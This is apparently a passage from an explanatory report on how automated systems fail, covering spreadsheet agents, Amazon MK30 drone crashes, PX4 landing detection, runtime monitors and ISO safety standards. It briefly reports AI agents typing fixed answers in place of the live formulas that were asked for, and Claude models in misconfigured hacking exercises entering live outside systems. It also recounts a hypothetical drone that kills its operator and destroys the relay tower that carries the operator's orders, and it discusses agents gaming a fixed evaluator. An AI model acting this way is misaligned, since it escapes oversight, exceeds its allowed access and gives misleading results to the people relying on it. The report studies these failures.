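| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a credit line stood unused |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
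| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product pass 100% |

Misreading and poor judgement explained 85 per cent of the Claude and GPT agents' failures, compared with 52 per cent of the other agents' failures. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building or delivering a workbook, but they didn't misread less often or show better judgement. The missing 46th payment is the sort of error that Panko's auditors look for, and such errors are becoming less important as agents improve.

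Some agents also built a summary cell that reads "OK" unless one of the sheet's checks reads "FAIL". A check that breaks returns an error value such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the summary still reads "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found this in dozens of workbooks. The cells recorded the breakdown correctly, but the summary formula didn't test for error values.

### Which repair would have worked

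| Failure | What would have prevented it | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Seek's price of 15 | A formula for how sales fall as the price rises | Representation |
| Gene symbols stored as dates | Setting the column to text before importing the data | Representation |
| Lost COVID-19 cases | Enough rows for every result | Representation |
| Average without five countries | The right range of rows | Plain mistake |
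| "OK" above a broken check | A formula that also tests for error values | Plain mistake |
| Monthly salary paid twice | Following the instructions | Plain mistake |
| Correct answers typed in as fixed numbers | A request and a test that demand live formulas | Written objective |
| Unused credit line | A sentence stating the usual practice | Written objective |

The typed-in answers belong under the written objective because a spreadsheet file already records whether a cell contains a formula, so the graders could have checked. The credit line is more debatable. An experienced banker wouldn't have needed the extra sentence, so one could equally blame the agent's lack of understanding.

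In this table, "representation" also covers either a lack of room in the file or a lack of knowledge on the user's part. The XLS format had run out of row numbers, so PHE couldn't have stored a longer list in one file however carefully its staff worked. Ordinary cells could have held the gene symbols and the demand formula. The geneticists only needed to know about a setting, but the owner of the firm needed to know how many people would buy at 15, and might have had to try that price to find out.

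## Whether more sensors would stop drones misjudging their situation

A drone measures its surroundings with sensors, so engineers can add another if the existing ones capture too little. Accidents since late 2024 suggest that this would help in some cases but not others. Two delivery drones shut off their propellers in mid-air because of false altitude readings, which a different kind of sensor might have contradicted. In other accidents the problem was a crane, a cable or wrong coordinates, and a better altimeter would not have helped.

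### From sensors to motors

An autonomous drone flies by repeating three steps. A filter estimates the drone's position and motion from sensor readings. The mission logic sets the next target, such as a point on the route, a height to hold or a place to land. The controller then uses the difference between the estimate and the target to compute a command for each motor.

Most of this loop works with quantities, so if the height estimate is a few centimetres out, the correction is only slightly wrong and does little harm. But whether the aircraft has landed is a yes-or-no question, and the answer determines whether the motors should run at all.

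### How an autopilot detects a landing

PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* explains how the open-source autopilot detects when drones that hover have landed. The detector passes through three states, each with stricter conditions than the last.

| State | Conditions | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Ground contact | No vertical or horizontal movement, low thrust, an instruction to descend (in some flight modes), and less than 1 metre to the ground if there is a distance sensor | Stops pushing the aircraft sideways |
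| Maybe landed | All of the above, plus no rotation, very low thrust and no free fall | Sets the thrust to zero |
| Landed | The earlier conditions still hold | Switches the motors off after a set delay |

The conditions must hold for 300 milliseconds before the detector moves to the next state, so the whole sequence takes at least 0.9 seconds. The wait triples if the drone has a distance sensor that can't get a reading, usually because the ground is too far away. If any condition fails, the detector leaves its current state at once.

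"Low thrust" depends on how much power the drone needs to hover. Suppose the minimum is 10 per cent of full thrust and the drone hovers at 50 per cent, which is PX4's default setting. The limit for ground contact is then

10 + 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 22 per cent

or 34 per cent if the software has its own estimate of the hover thrust, because the factor is then 0.6. For "maybe landed" the factor is 0.1 and the limit 14 per cent.

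Thrust is good evidence of whether a drone has landed because an aircraft in the air has to support its own weight. If the propellers are barely pushing and the drone isn't falling, something else must be holding it up. The detector is built on the assumption that this is the ground. That would be wrong for a drone stuck in a tree, though a distance sensor would usually measure more than a metre of air underneath.

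The thrust limits also depend on a hover setting that a person enters. If a light drone hovers at 20 per cent thrust but its owner has left the setting at 50, its thrust in ordinary flight falls below the 22 per cent limit. According to PX4, a wrong hover setting can cause false detections in the air, and the aircraft then "twitches" as its motors slow down and immediately speed up again.

The twitch is alarming to watch, but it means that the software has recovered from its mistake. At "maybe landed", the software cuts the thrust while it can still restore it. A drone on the ground stays where it is, but one in the air starts to fall, so it no longer meets the conditions for "maybe landed" and the detector leaves that state. Cutting the thrust therefore lets the software distinguish two situations that had given it the same input. A drone without thrust falls about 44 centimetres in 300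 milliseconds, which matters little at a height of 50 metres.

A missing sensor makes PX4's landing test easier to pass, because the software treats a condition as true if the drone has no instrument to check it. Otherwise, a drone without a distance sensor could never register a landing. When the only data are thrust and rate of rotation, the detector compensates by requiring eight seconds of low thrust without rotation.

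Because the detector reports a landing only when every condition holds, a distance sensor stuck at zero does no more harm than a missing one. The drone would still have to stop moving and reduce its thrust first. A sensor stuck at three metres would prevent the detector from reporting a landing, so the motors would keep running on the ground.

### Two shutdowns at Pendleton

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, describes two crashes on 16 December 2024, when Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m. one drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers, fell and broke apart. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres), over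 a taxiway.

According to this account, both drones were flying through light rain. The MK30 used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to judge its height. According to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents reviewed by Bloomberg, a software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. DroneDJ (2025) reported that the update had increased the sensors' sensitivity. The false readings indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software shut down the propellers as it would after a landing.

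According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record for one of the crashes, the NTSB found that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The finding does not mention rain, and FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

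The two accounts may be compatible. For another MK30 accident at Pendleton, in February 2025, the NTSB used a weather reading taken a nautical mile away and 20 minutes after the event. If it did something similar for December, it could have missed a light shower over the drones. The evidence for the bad altitude reading and the role of the update is stronger than the evidence for rain.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also detected the ground with two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when the drone touched down. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Engineers removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one source pointed out that the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops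 its packages from about 13 feet.

Three people told Bloomberg that a backup of this kind might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and regulators had reviewed the design.

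If only the lidar had been wrong, working switches would have overridden it, though Kudrna is right that nobody can be certain what a different aircraft would have done. According to Claims Journal, she also said that Amazon was by then using several sensor inputs to rule out accidents from a faulty lidar reading. Either those inputs were already in use in December and didn't prevent the shutdowns, or Amazon added them later, evidently because it had decided that the lidar needed a check. Kudrna declined to explain how the altitude system worked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's changes on 12 March 2025, and deliveries resumed in April.

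Checking for free fall after the shutdown might also have helped. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes about 3.7 seconds. Software that detected the fall within the first half-second would have had about three seconds to restart the propellers, though the MK30 might not have been able to recover in that time.

### What a second sensor adds

As with the A320's spoilers, the software needs strong evidence of a landing before it acts. If cutting power in flight costs 1,000 and leaving the motors on after a landing costs 1, cutting is better only if

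1,000p < 1 − p

where p is the probability that the drone is airborne. This means that p must be below 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the drone is equally likely to be in the air or on the ground before the software checks any sensor, and that each sensor is wrong once in 100 readings in either situation. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a reading of "ground" are

airborne : landed = P(reading if airborne) : P(reading if landed)

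With one sensor reading "ground", the odds that the drone is still flying are 0.01 to 0.99, or 1 to 99. The drone has probably landed, but a 1 per cent chance that it's still flying is ten times too high. If a second sensor also reads "ground" and its errors are independent of the first's, both figures in the odds are squared.

| Sensors that read "ground" | Odds, airborne to landed | Cheaper decision |
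|---|---|---|
| One | 1 to 99 | Keep the motors on |
| Two with independent errors | 1 to 9,801 | Cut the power |
| Two, with half of each one's false readings in flight coming from shared faults | 1 to 195 | Keep the motors on |
| Two, in rain that always makes both read "ground" | 1 to 1 | Keep the motors on |

The third row shows the usual difficulty with backups. Rain makes both sensors wrong together in 0.5 per cent of readings in flight, so the second sensor only halves the risk instead of dividing it by 99. Adding more sensors with the same weakness would not reduce that 0.5 per cent. The decision to cut power would be safe only if shared faults affected fewer than about 1 in 1,100 readings in flight.

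In the last row the sensors provide no information, because they would give the same readings at any height. But the software can use that row only if a rain sensor or a weather report indicates rain. Without either, it has to use the average error rate, which is far too low in a shower.

The error rates are also part of the world model, and a software update can make them wrong. If engineers had measured the lidar's reliability before the update at Pendleton, their figures would no longer have applied. Drones with the same software share its faults, so flying several of them does not provide independent evidence either. The second crash at Pendleton, four minutes after the first, illustrates this.

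A contact switch fails for different reasons than a laser sensor does. Mud might jam the switch, but rain that interferes with the laser beam won't press it. How much protection the switch gives depends partly on how the software combines the signals. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be in the air or on the ground, and has three sensors with independent errors, each wrong once in 100 readings as before.

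| Rule for cutting power | Wrongly cuts in flight | Fails to cut after landing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.149 |
| All three agree | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.015 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree cuts the expected loss to about a tenth, because it causes fewer crashes, though it makes many harmless mistakes. It is still safer if rain makes the lidar read "ground" every time. The two-of-three rule then cuts the power if either switch is faulty, which happens in about 2 per cent of readings. Requiring all three cuts it only if both switches are faulty, which happens in 0.01 per cent. The MK27's vote would therefore have protected well against the December fault only if its switches were much more reliable than the sensors in this example, as simple metal prongs probably are. PX4 requires every condition it can check, which is a better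 rule when crashes do far more damage than the other mistakes.

### A crane between two inspections

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights struck the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane reached a building site at 5:30 a.m., and the morning scan at about 6:58 found nothing in the way. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49.

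The route ran at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet. Even if both figures were exact, the drones would have had less than three feet of clearance. The operator estimated that the collisions happened at 150 to 165 feet, which conflicts with the first drone's last recorded height of about 200 feet.

The morning scan gave an accurate picture of the area at 6:58. Using it at 9:49 required the domain assumption that nothing tall would go up in between. More precise altitude sensors would have kept the drones closer to their route, but the route now had a crane in it. Amazon could have asked builders to report cranes or scanned more often, but even hourly scans would leave up to an hour in which a crane might appear.

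The MK30 has forward-looking sensors, which could detect an object missing from the map. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as saying that the drones carry sense-and-avoid technology. This technology did not prevent either collision. The published findings don't explain why, so it is unclear whether the sensors missed the crane or the software responded too late.

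The second collision might have been avoidable even if the drone never detected the crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent copy of the record, says that the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25. The first drone's data had stopped more than seven minutes earlier, on the same eastward part of the route. A rule to suspend a route whenever an aircraft on it disappears would have kept the second drone on the ground, if the operator's system was receiving the first drone's data during the flight.

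The second drone's record ends with a drop from about 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds. FLYING says it is unclear whether the drop came before the impact. The drone was heading east and its last position was about 160 feet east of the crane, so it probably hit the boom before it dropped. An association of aircraft owners and pilots argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes indicated a systemic problem. As of late November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating.

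### Cables above the garden

On 18 November 2025, weeks after the crane collisions, an MK30 delivered a package to a garden in Waco, Texas, and clipped an internet cable as it rose. The drone damaged its propellers and made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it scans for a clear spot and lands there. Amazon reported the incident itself. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB classed the incident as too minor to investigate.

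A similar accident a year later did more damage. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away it struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. It hit a neighbour's garage and got tangled in power lines, and the electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Nobody was hurt. The customer, Jim Brennan, saw that the drone was underneath a wire and expected it to "come up under that wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*).

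Investigators have not yet given a cause for the Michigan crash. By 25 November the FAA had opened an investigation, and the NTSB was gathering information but had not decided whether to open its own. The drone's sensors may have missed the cable, or the software may have had a usable reading and climbed anyway.

Thin cables are hard to detect. At a distance of 10 metres, a cable 1 centimetre thick spans about 0.001 radians. A camera that spreads a 90-degree view over 1,000 pixels covers about 0.0016 radians per pixel, so the cable would be about two-thirds of a pixel wide. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the MK30's cameras. Adding a second camera of the same type wouldn't make the cable any wider in the image, but a camera with a narrower view or more pixels would.

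The drone had also just come down without hitting the cable, so it either descended at an angle, moved sideways before climbing, or narrowly missed the cable on the way down. If it cleared the cable by a good margin, software that retraced the same path upwards could have avoided the cable without detecting it. Retracing the path uses information the drone already has, though gusts and swinging cables would make it less reliable.

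Amazon says it makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day. At that rate, something that goes wrong once in a million flights will happen about twice a year. Fixed rules for cables, cranes and other hazards therefore need to cover situations that an engineer might never meet in testing. The reported crashes don't give a reliable accident rate, because minor incidents may go unreported and the number of flights has grown quickly. At least one other drone has hit a building. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reports that an MK30 hit an apartment block in Richardson a few months after the Waco incident.

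Even a drone that correctly detects one obstacle may hit another while avoiding it. In the Pendleton accident of February 2025, Amazon was testing the MK30's safe contingent landing. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributes the accident to the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident, and the NTSB does not explain the climb.

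### A light show in the wrong place

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew 500 small drones in a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several collided after take-off and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him.

The drones had been given the wrong positions. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports the NTSB's September 2026 finding that the pilot had entered a centre for the show about 5 metres from the intended one and a heading about 7 degrees off. The show moved roughly 18 metres closer to the spectators. When someone adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over where the drones were standing.

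A 7-degree rotation moves a point that is 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. Adding the 5-metre error gives about 17 metres, so two modest errors could account for nearly all of the reported shift.

The preparations had been hurried. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says that about five drones did not accept their launch data at first, and that all 500 were on the network only about five minutes before the show. After a restart, every system showed green except for two drones, which the crew removed. But the file with the final flight paths had not been sent to the drones. The green lights indicated that the drones were ready to fly, but nobody had checked the paths they would fly.

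More accurate navigation would not have helped, because the drones' planned positions were wrong. The geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain the aircraft, did not keep them away from the audience because the same rotation had moved it too. The flight paths and the geofence shared an error, as two lidars can in rain. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had also reduced its standard buffer for the boundary from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still used the old value.

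The missing check might not have needed a new sensor here either. The drones stood in a grid and had their own satellite positions, so software could have compared the grid's centre and direction with the values the pilot entered, and refused to launch if they differed. This check might have missed a 5-metre error if the receivers were not accurate enough, but a rotated grid would have been easier to detect because it shows in the drones' positions relative to each other. Sky Elements instead proposed more time on site, extra training and a second person to confirm that the crew had completed every step. After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because they judged that pausing it would be more dangerous.

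### Learned control

In the systems above, engineers wrote the important rules by hand. Drone racing provides the best evidence on pilots that learn. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a neural network that learned to race in simulation. At each step its reward was roughly

progress towards the next gate + a bonus for keeping the gate in view − a penalty for abrupt commands − a penalty for crashing

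The progress term measures how many metres closer to the gate the drone has moved. The drone loses as much reward by flying away from the gate as it earns by flying towards it, so circling in front of it earns nothing. The reward for the boat that went round hitting green blocks had no such safeguard. The bonus for keeping the gate in view matters because Swift used its camera to work out its position. A fast turn that lost sight of the gate would have made that estimate worse, so the objective affected what the drone could register.

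The drone Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. Its network received data about the drone's motion, the next gate and the network's previous command, but not about the other drone. A heavier penalty for hitting an opponent therefore could not have taught it to steer around one. To learn that, it would have needed data about the opponent and practice against other drones.

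Kaufmann and colleagues also had to correct the simulation. They recorded real flights, measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and trained the network further with those differences included. This narrowed the gap between simulation and reality for that track and room. They warned that Swift could fail if the surroundings changed from how they looked in training, for instance because of different light. Unlike human pilots, Swift had not learned to recover from a crash when the drone still worked.

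In April 2025, a drone flown by a learned program from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi using a single forward-facing camera. A race track has gates in known places and no new obstacles, such as a crane going up nearby, so the win doesn't show that one camera is enough for delivering parcels.

A general-purpose language model has learned about cranes and cables from text, so it represents more of the world than a landing detector does. It might be useful for checking a flight plan, for example after another aircraft vanished on the same route.

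The most famous story about a learning drone describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was responsible for AI testing in the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for a strike. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. News organisations reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment", and the Air Force denied having run such a test.

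The story is still a clear example of an objective that leaves something out, and it does not depend on poor sensors. To behave this way, a drone would need a means of attacking the operator and some way to learn that the operator's orders lowered its score. Better sensors could make such an attack easier, since a drone that can't locate its operator or the tower would have trouble aiming at either.

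## Whether a program's limits can be settled before it is used

Amazon's drones had trouble with a crane that had gone up since the morning scan, and with lidar readings that a software update had made less reliable. Engineers disagree about how many such problems they can settle in advance. Supporters of bounded use think they can state the conditions a system is meant for, then prove or test that it works in them. Sceptics reply that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed.

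### Operating limits

Bounded use starts from *operating limits*, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines them as the conditions "under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". They can cover places, times, weather and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. On the scale of automation that the standard uses, only a level 5 system, which could drive anywhere, has no such limits.

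*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must be inside a cone that starts 3 nautical miles out, descending at between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and rolling no more than 10 degrees either way. When the researchers checked 12,212 training images from a dataset made for this task, only about 64 per cent showed the runway from inside the cone.

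Coarse limits can rule out much of what a system can do. *When and How Severely* (2026) found that a single limit on sensor noise was too strict for four of six driving scenarios. Separate limits would let the vehicle do more, but it would have to recognise which scenario it was in.

AI systems outside transport rarely have such limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes them for AI in general, because most audits cover a system's overall properties but not where people will use it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that limits can depend on permission as well as ability. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at hours when the hospital forbids it. Once the robot leaves its certified domain, it loses every guarantee that depended on that domain.

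### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and assumes that the intended function is safe. The newer ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous without any such fault. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. ISO calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a *triggering condition* and the inaccurate recognition a *performance insufficiency*.

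The other weakness it covers is an *insufficiency of specification*. One example is a cruise control whose incomplete specification lets it follow the car in front too closely, which is a requirement gap. Another ISO example, a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign, could equally be a model gap if the people who wrote it didn't know such signs existed.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Much of the work is finding unknown hazards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that generate layouts for a simulator. If a layout makes the navigation software break a safety boundary, engineers add it to the known hazards and reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

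Some hazards will remain undiscovered, so the standard also asks for evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the calculation for unintended braking. If such events occur independently at a constant average rate A, the probability of driving a distance d without one is e^(−A × d). Setting this equal to α, the accepted risk of passing a vehicle that is too dangerous, gives

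d = −ln(α) / A

If the highest acceptable rate is one unintended braking per million kilometres and α is 5 per cent, the vehicle must drive 3 million kilometres without any. Passing this test puts an upper limit on the risk from hazards nobody has thought of, provided they can occur on the test routes.

Even good vehicles often fail the test. One that brakes without cause at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one that does so at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. After a failure, engineers can't extend the test, because that would raise the risk of passing a bad vehicle. They have to start again, often with a modified system.

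For rarer and more serious events, the test distances become impractical. A limit of one event per 100 million kilometres requires 300 million kilometres of driving, which would take 100 cars nearly seven years at an average of 50 kilometres per hour, day and night. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance. One is to allow for events that cause no harm. If the limit of one per million kilometres applies to collisions, and only one unintended braking in ten causes a collision, the required distance falls to 300,000 kilometres. They found substantial shortcomings or unfinished work in all ten approaches, and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

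Passing such a test also doesn't show how well each part has to work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to turn a risk target for the vehicle into performance requirements that engineers can check for each component.

### What a proof can settle

Formal verification avoids sampling, because one proof can close the evaluation gap for every situation in the world model. Engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

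Krentsel and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can certify the other two gaps closed in general, give a case in which both do close. An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and must return

(x + y) mod 256

so that 200 and 100 give 44. The intent is limited to this one property, so the written objective can state it exactly. The model contains every possible pair of inputs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic. There are only 65,536 pairs, and an engineer could try them all. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, so there a proof is the only practical way to cover every case.

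The result doesn't cover how fast the adder works, how much power it uses or how it behaves when hot. Covering these would require additions to the objective and the model, and the additions could have gaps of their own. The result also wouldn't help a shopkeeper whose till used the adder and charged 44 for goods worth 300. The circuit and the proof would be the same, but the shopkeeper would want something different from the adder. The proof closes the gaps in the objective and the model only because someone has fixed both what people want and what can happen.

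Engineers come closer to these conditions when they speed up an existing program than when they write a new one. They can require the new version to behave like the old one, so they don't have to state every rule again. The new version may still repeat the old one's mistakes. Tests also compare the two versions only on the inputs they use, so if no test stores a 4-megabyte value, nobody has checked that the new version handles one correctly.

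### The argument against certification

Krentsel and colleagues argue that open and changing systems are different. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the behaviours the written objective permits are exactly those that the responsible people would accept. Their argument, slightly rearranged, runs as follows:

1. People would have to state or record their judgement of every relevant behaviour. But some of their intent is tacit, and they can often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks.
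2. They also revise their intent when they see results, so a complete record of today's judgements could be wrong tomorrow.
3. Even if their judgements never changed, they would need a list of every condition that could affect the result. That list would be a world model with nothing relevant missing, so closing the requirement gap requires closing the model gap too.
4. Nobody can show from inside a model that it leaves out nothing important. A fuller description is another model, as Smith argued about proofs of correctness.
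5. Testing in the real world avoids relying on a description. But many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and some don't exist yet.
6. The world keeps changing, sometimes because of the program itself, so an adequate model can become inadequate.

The first five steps also apply to bridges, which people reasonably drive across even though no engineer can list everything that might bring one down. The steps show that certainty is unavailable, but not how large the gaps are or how often they do harm. Supporters of bounded use can accept all five and point out that ISO 21448 requires only the absence of unreasonable risk.

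The argument also sets a higher standard than safety requires. A written objective can forbid some acceptable behaviours without doing harm, so it doesn't have to permit exactly the acceptable ones. A lift that won't move when it is more than half full would annoy people without endangering them. Engineers still can't be certain that everything they permit is acceptable, but they can leave a margin for error.

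The sixth step has more practical force. The road test assumes a constant rate of hazardous events, and a change in traffic, weather or software can alter that rate. What Krentsel and colleagues say about AI agents weakens the test further. Agents can revise a program against the same evaluator far faster than people can. A 5 per cent risk of passing a bad system applies to one system tested once. If an agent submits 20 bad versions to equally strict and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

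1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

The store that regenerated its data also came from a repeated search against a fixed benchmark. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final test on inputs the search has never used. That test would bring the chosen version's risk back to the original 5 per cent, as long as nobody used the result to keep searching.

Even a clearly stated limit may be false. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, including hacking exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models were told they had no internet access. In three runs, a misconfigured environment gave the models access, and they entered the live systems of three organisations, treating these as part of the exercise. Such failures were rare, but nobody had verified the isolation on which the exercise depended.

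The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Krentsel and colleagues accept that evidence gathered before release can narrow both gaps, and would devote more resources to it where failure would be serious. ISO also requires manufacturers to plan for monitoring vehicles in use, under a clause it added in 2022. The two sides differ mainly over how much freedom a system should have based on the evidence gathered before release.

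### Monitoring assumptions during use

A runtime monitor checks whether an assumption still holds while the system runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each condition, the assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event.

At the railway crossing, a monitor could measure each train's speed and lower the gate early for a fast one, but it must detect the train in time for the gate to close. The gate needs 10 seconds, and a train travelling at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time, so a speed sensor at the original 200 metres would detect the problem too late.

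Such a monitor addresses the model gap. It can reveal a failed assumption before anyone is hurt, though it doesn't make the model more accurate by itself.

Dario and colleagues measured how well this works for their runway detector. The network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic runway images that were not in its training data. They tried three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the landing cone. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was unusual compared with the training data. The third flagged unusual activity inside the network.

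| Monitors in use | Images with errors let through | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network activity | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating limits and network activity | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of all the images, and the last is calculated from them. Together, the monitors nearly halved the errors let through, but they rejected 41 per cent of the images. The system was wrong on accepted images almost as often as before. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the errors let through to 12.0 per cent, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical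 use.

The monitors did better on some deliberately degraded images. With the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor for unusual images rejected every one. With a moderate "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6 per cent, and the same monitor let 32.7 per cent through. Blurred images can evidently be ordinary by the monitor's four measures of brightness and detail and still cause the network to fail.

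A monitor that receives the same input as the program also can't distinguish situations that look identical in that input. The check on the landing cone used position data from outside the image, but the dataset had no weather records, so the check couldn't test the limit on fog and rain. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding independent measurements, since a monitor based on the same documents as the program may omit the same things.

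### Asking a person, or stopping

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe response. For automated vehicles, ISO defines a *minimal risk condition* as a state that reduces risk when the vehicle can't finish its trip. At level 3 of driving automation, the vehicle can rely on a person who is ready to take over, but at level 4 it must reach that condition by itself.

Asking a person can narrow the requirement gap, because they may supply a judgement nobody had written down. Stopping narrows neither gap but can limit the damage, much as planning for the worst reward kept the robot away from lava. However, stopping isn't always as safe as pulling over in a car. A drone, for example, falls if it cuts its motors.

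A program that asks people for help can be delayed when many requests arrive at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests formed a backlog that delayed them and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which can cut cars off from the people they rely on.

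Staff can easily handle a request from one car at an odd junction. But the arrangement works only while most requests arrive at different times, and a citywide blackout makes them arrive together, just as rain can make two sensors wrong at once. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately.

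Krentsel and colleagues also point out that people who handle only the rare, difficult cases lose the routine practice that would help them respond well. If nobody is available to answer, Krentsel and colleagues would limit an agent to actions it can undo.

### Staged release and revision

Developers can also expose a system to the world gradually. Krentsel and colleagues suggest starting with simulations and recorded traffic, then running the new program alongside the old one without letting it affect users. Developers would next release it to a small group, then gradually to everyone else, with automatic checks and a tested way to return to the old program. This narrows the model gap because the program runs under real conditions instead of assumed ones. Users may also object to results that nobody had thought to forbid, which helps narrow the requirement gap.

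Small trials cause delay and put the first users at some risk. They also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. For a 95 per cent chance, developers would need about 3 million uses, by the same arithmetic as the road test.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend an *assurance-revision loop* after a failure. Engineers preserve the evidence and decide whether the program, the objective, the world model, the tests or a safeguard was at fault. They revise whatever was wrong, repeat the development and testing, and release the result gradually. For the key-value store, they would correct the written objective and the benchmark, and perhaps monitor whether the store returns what clients wrote.

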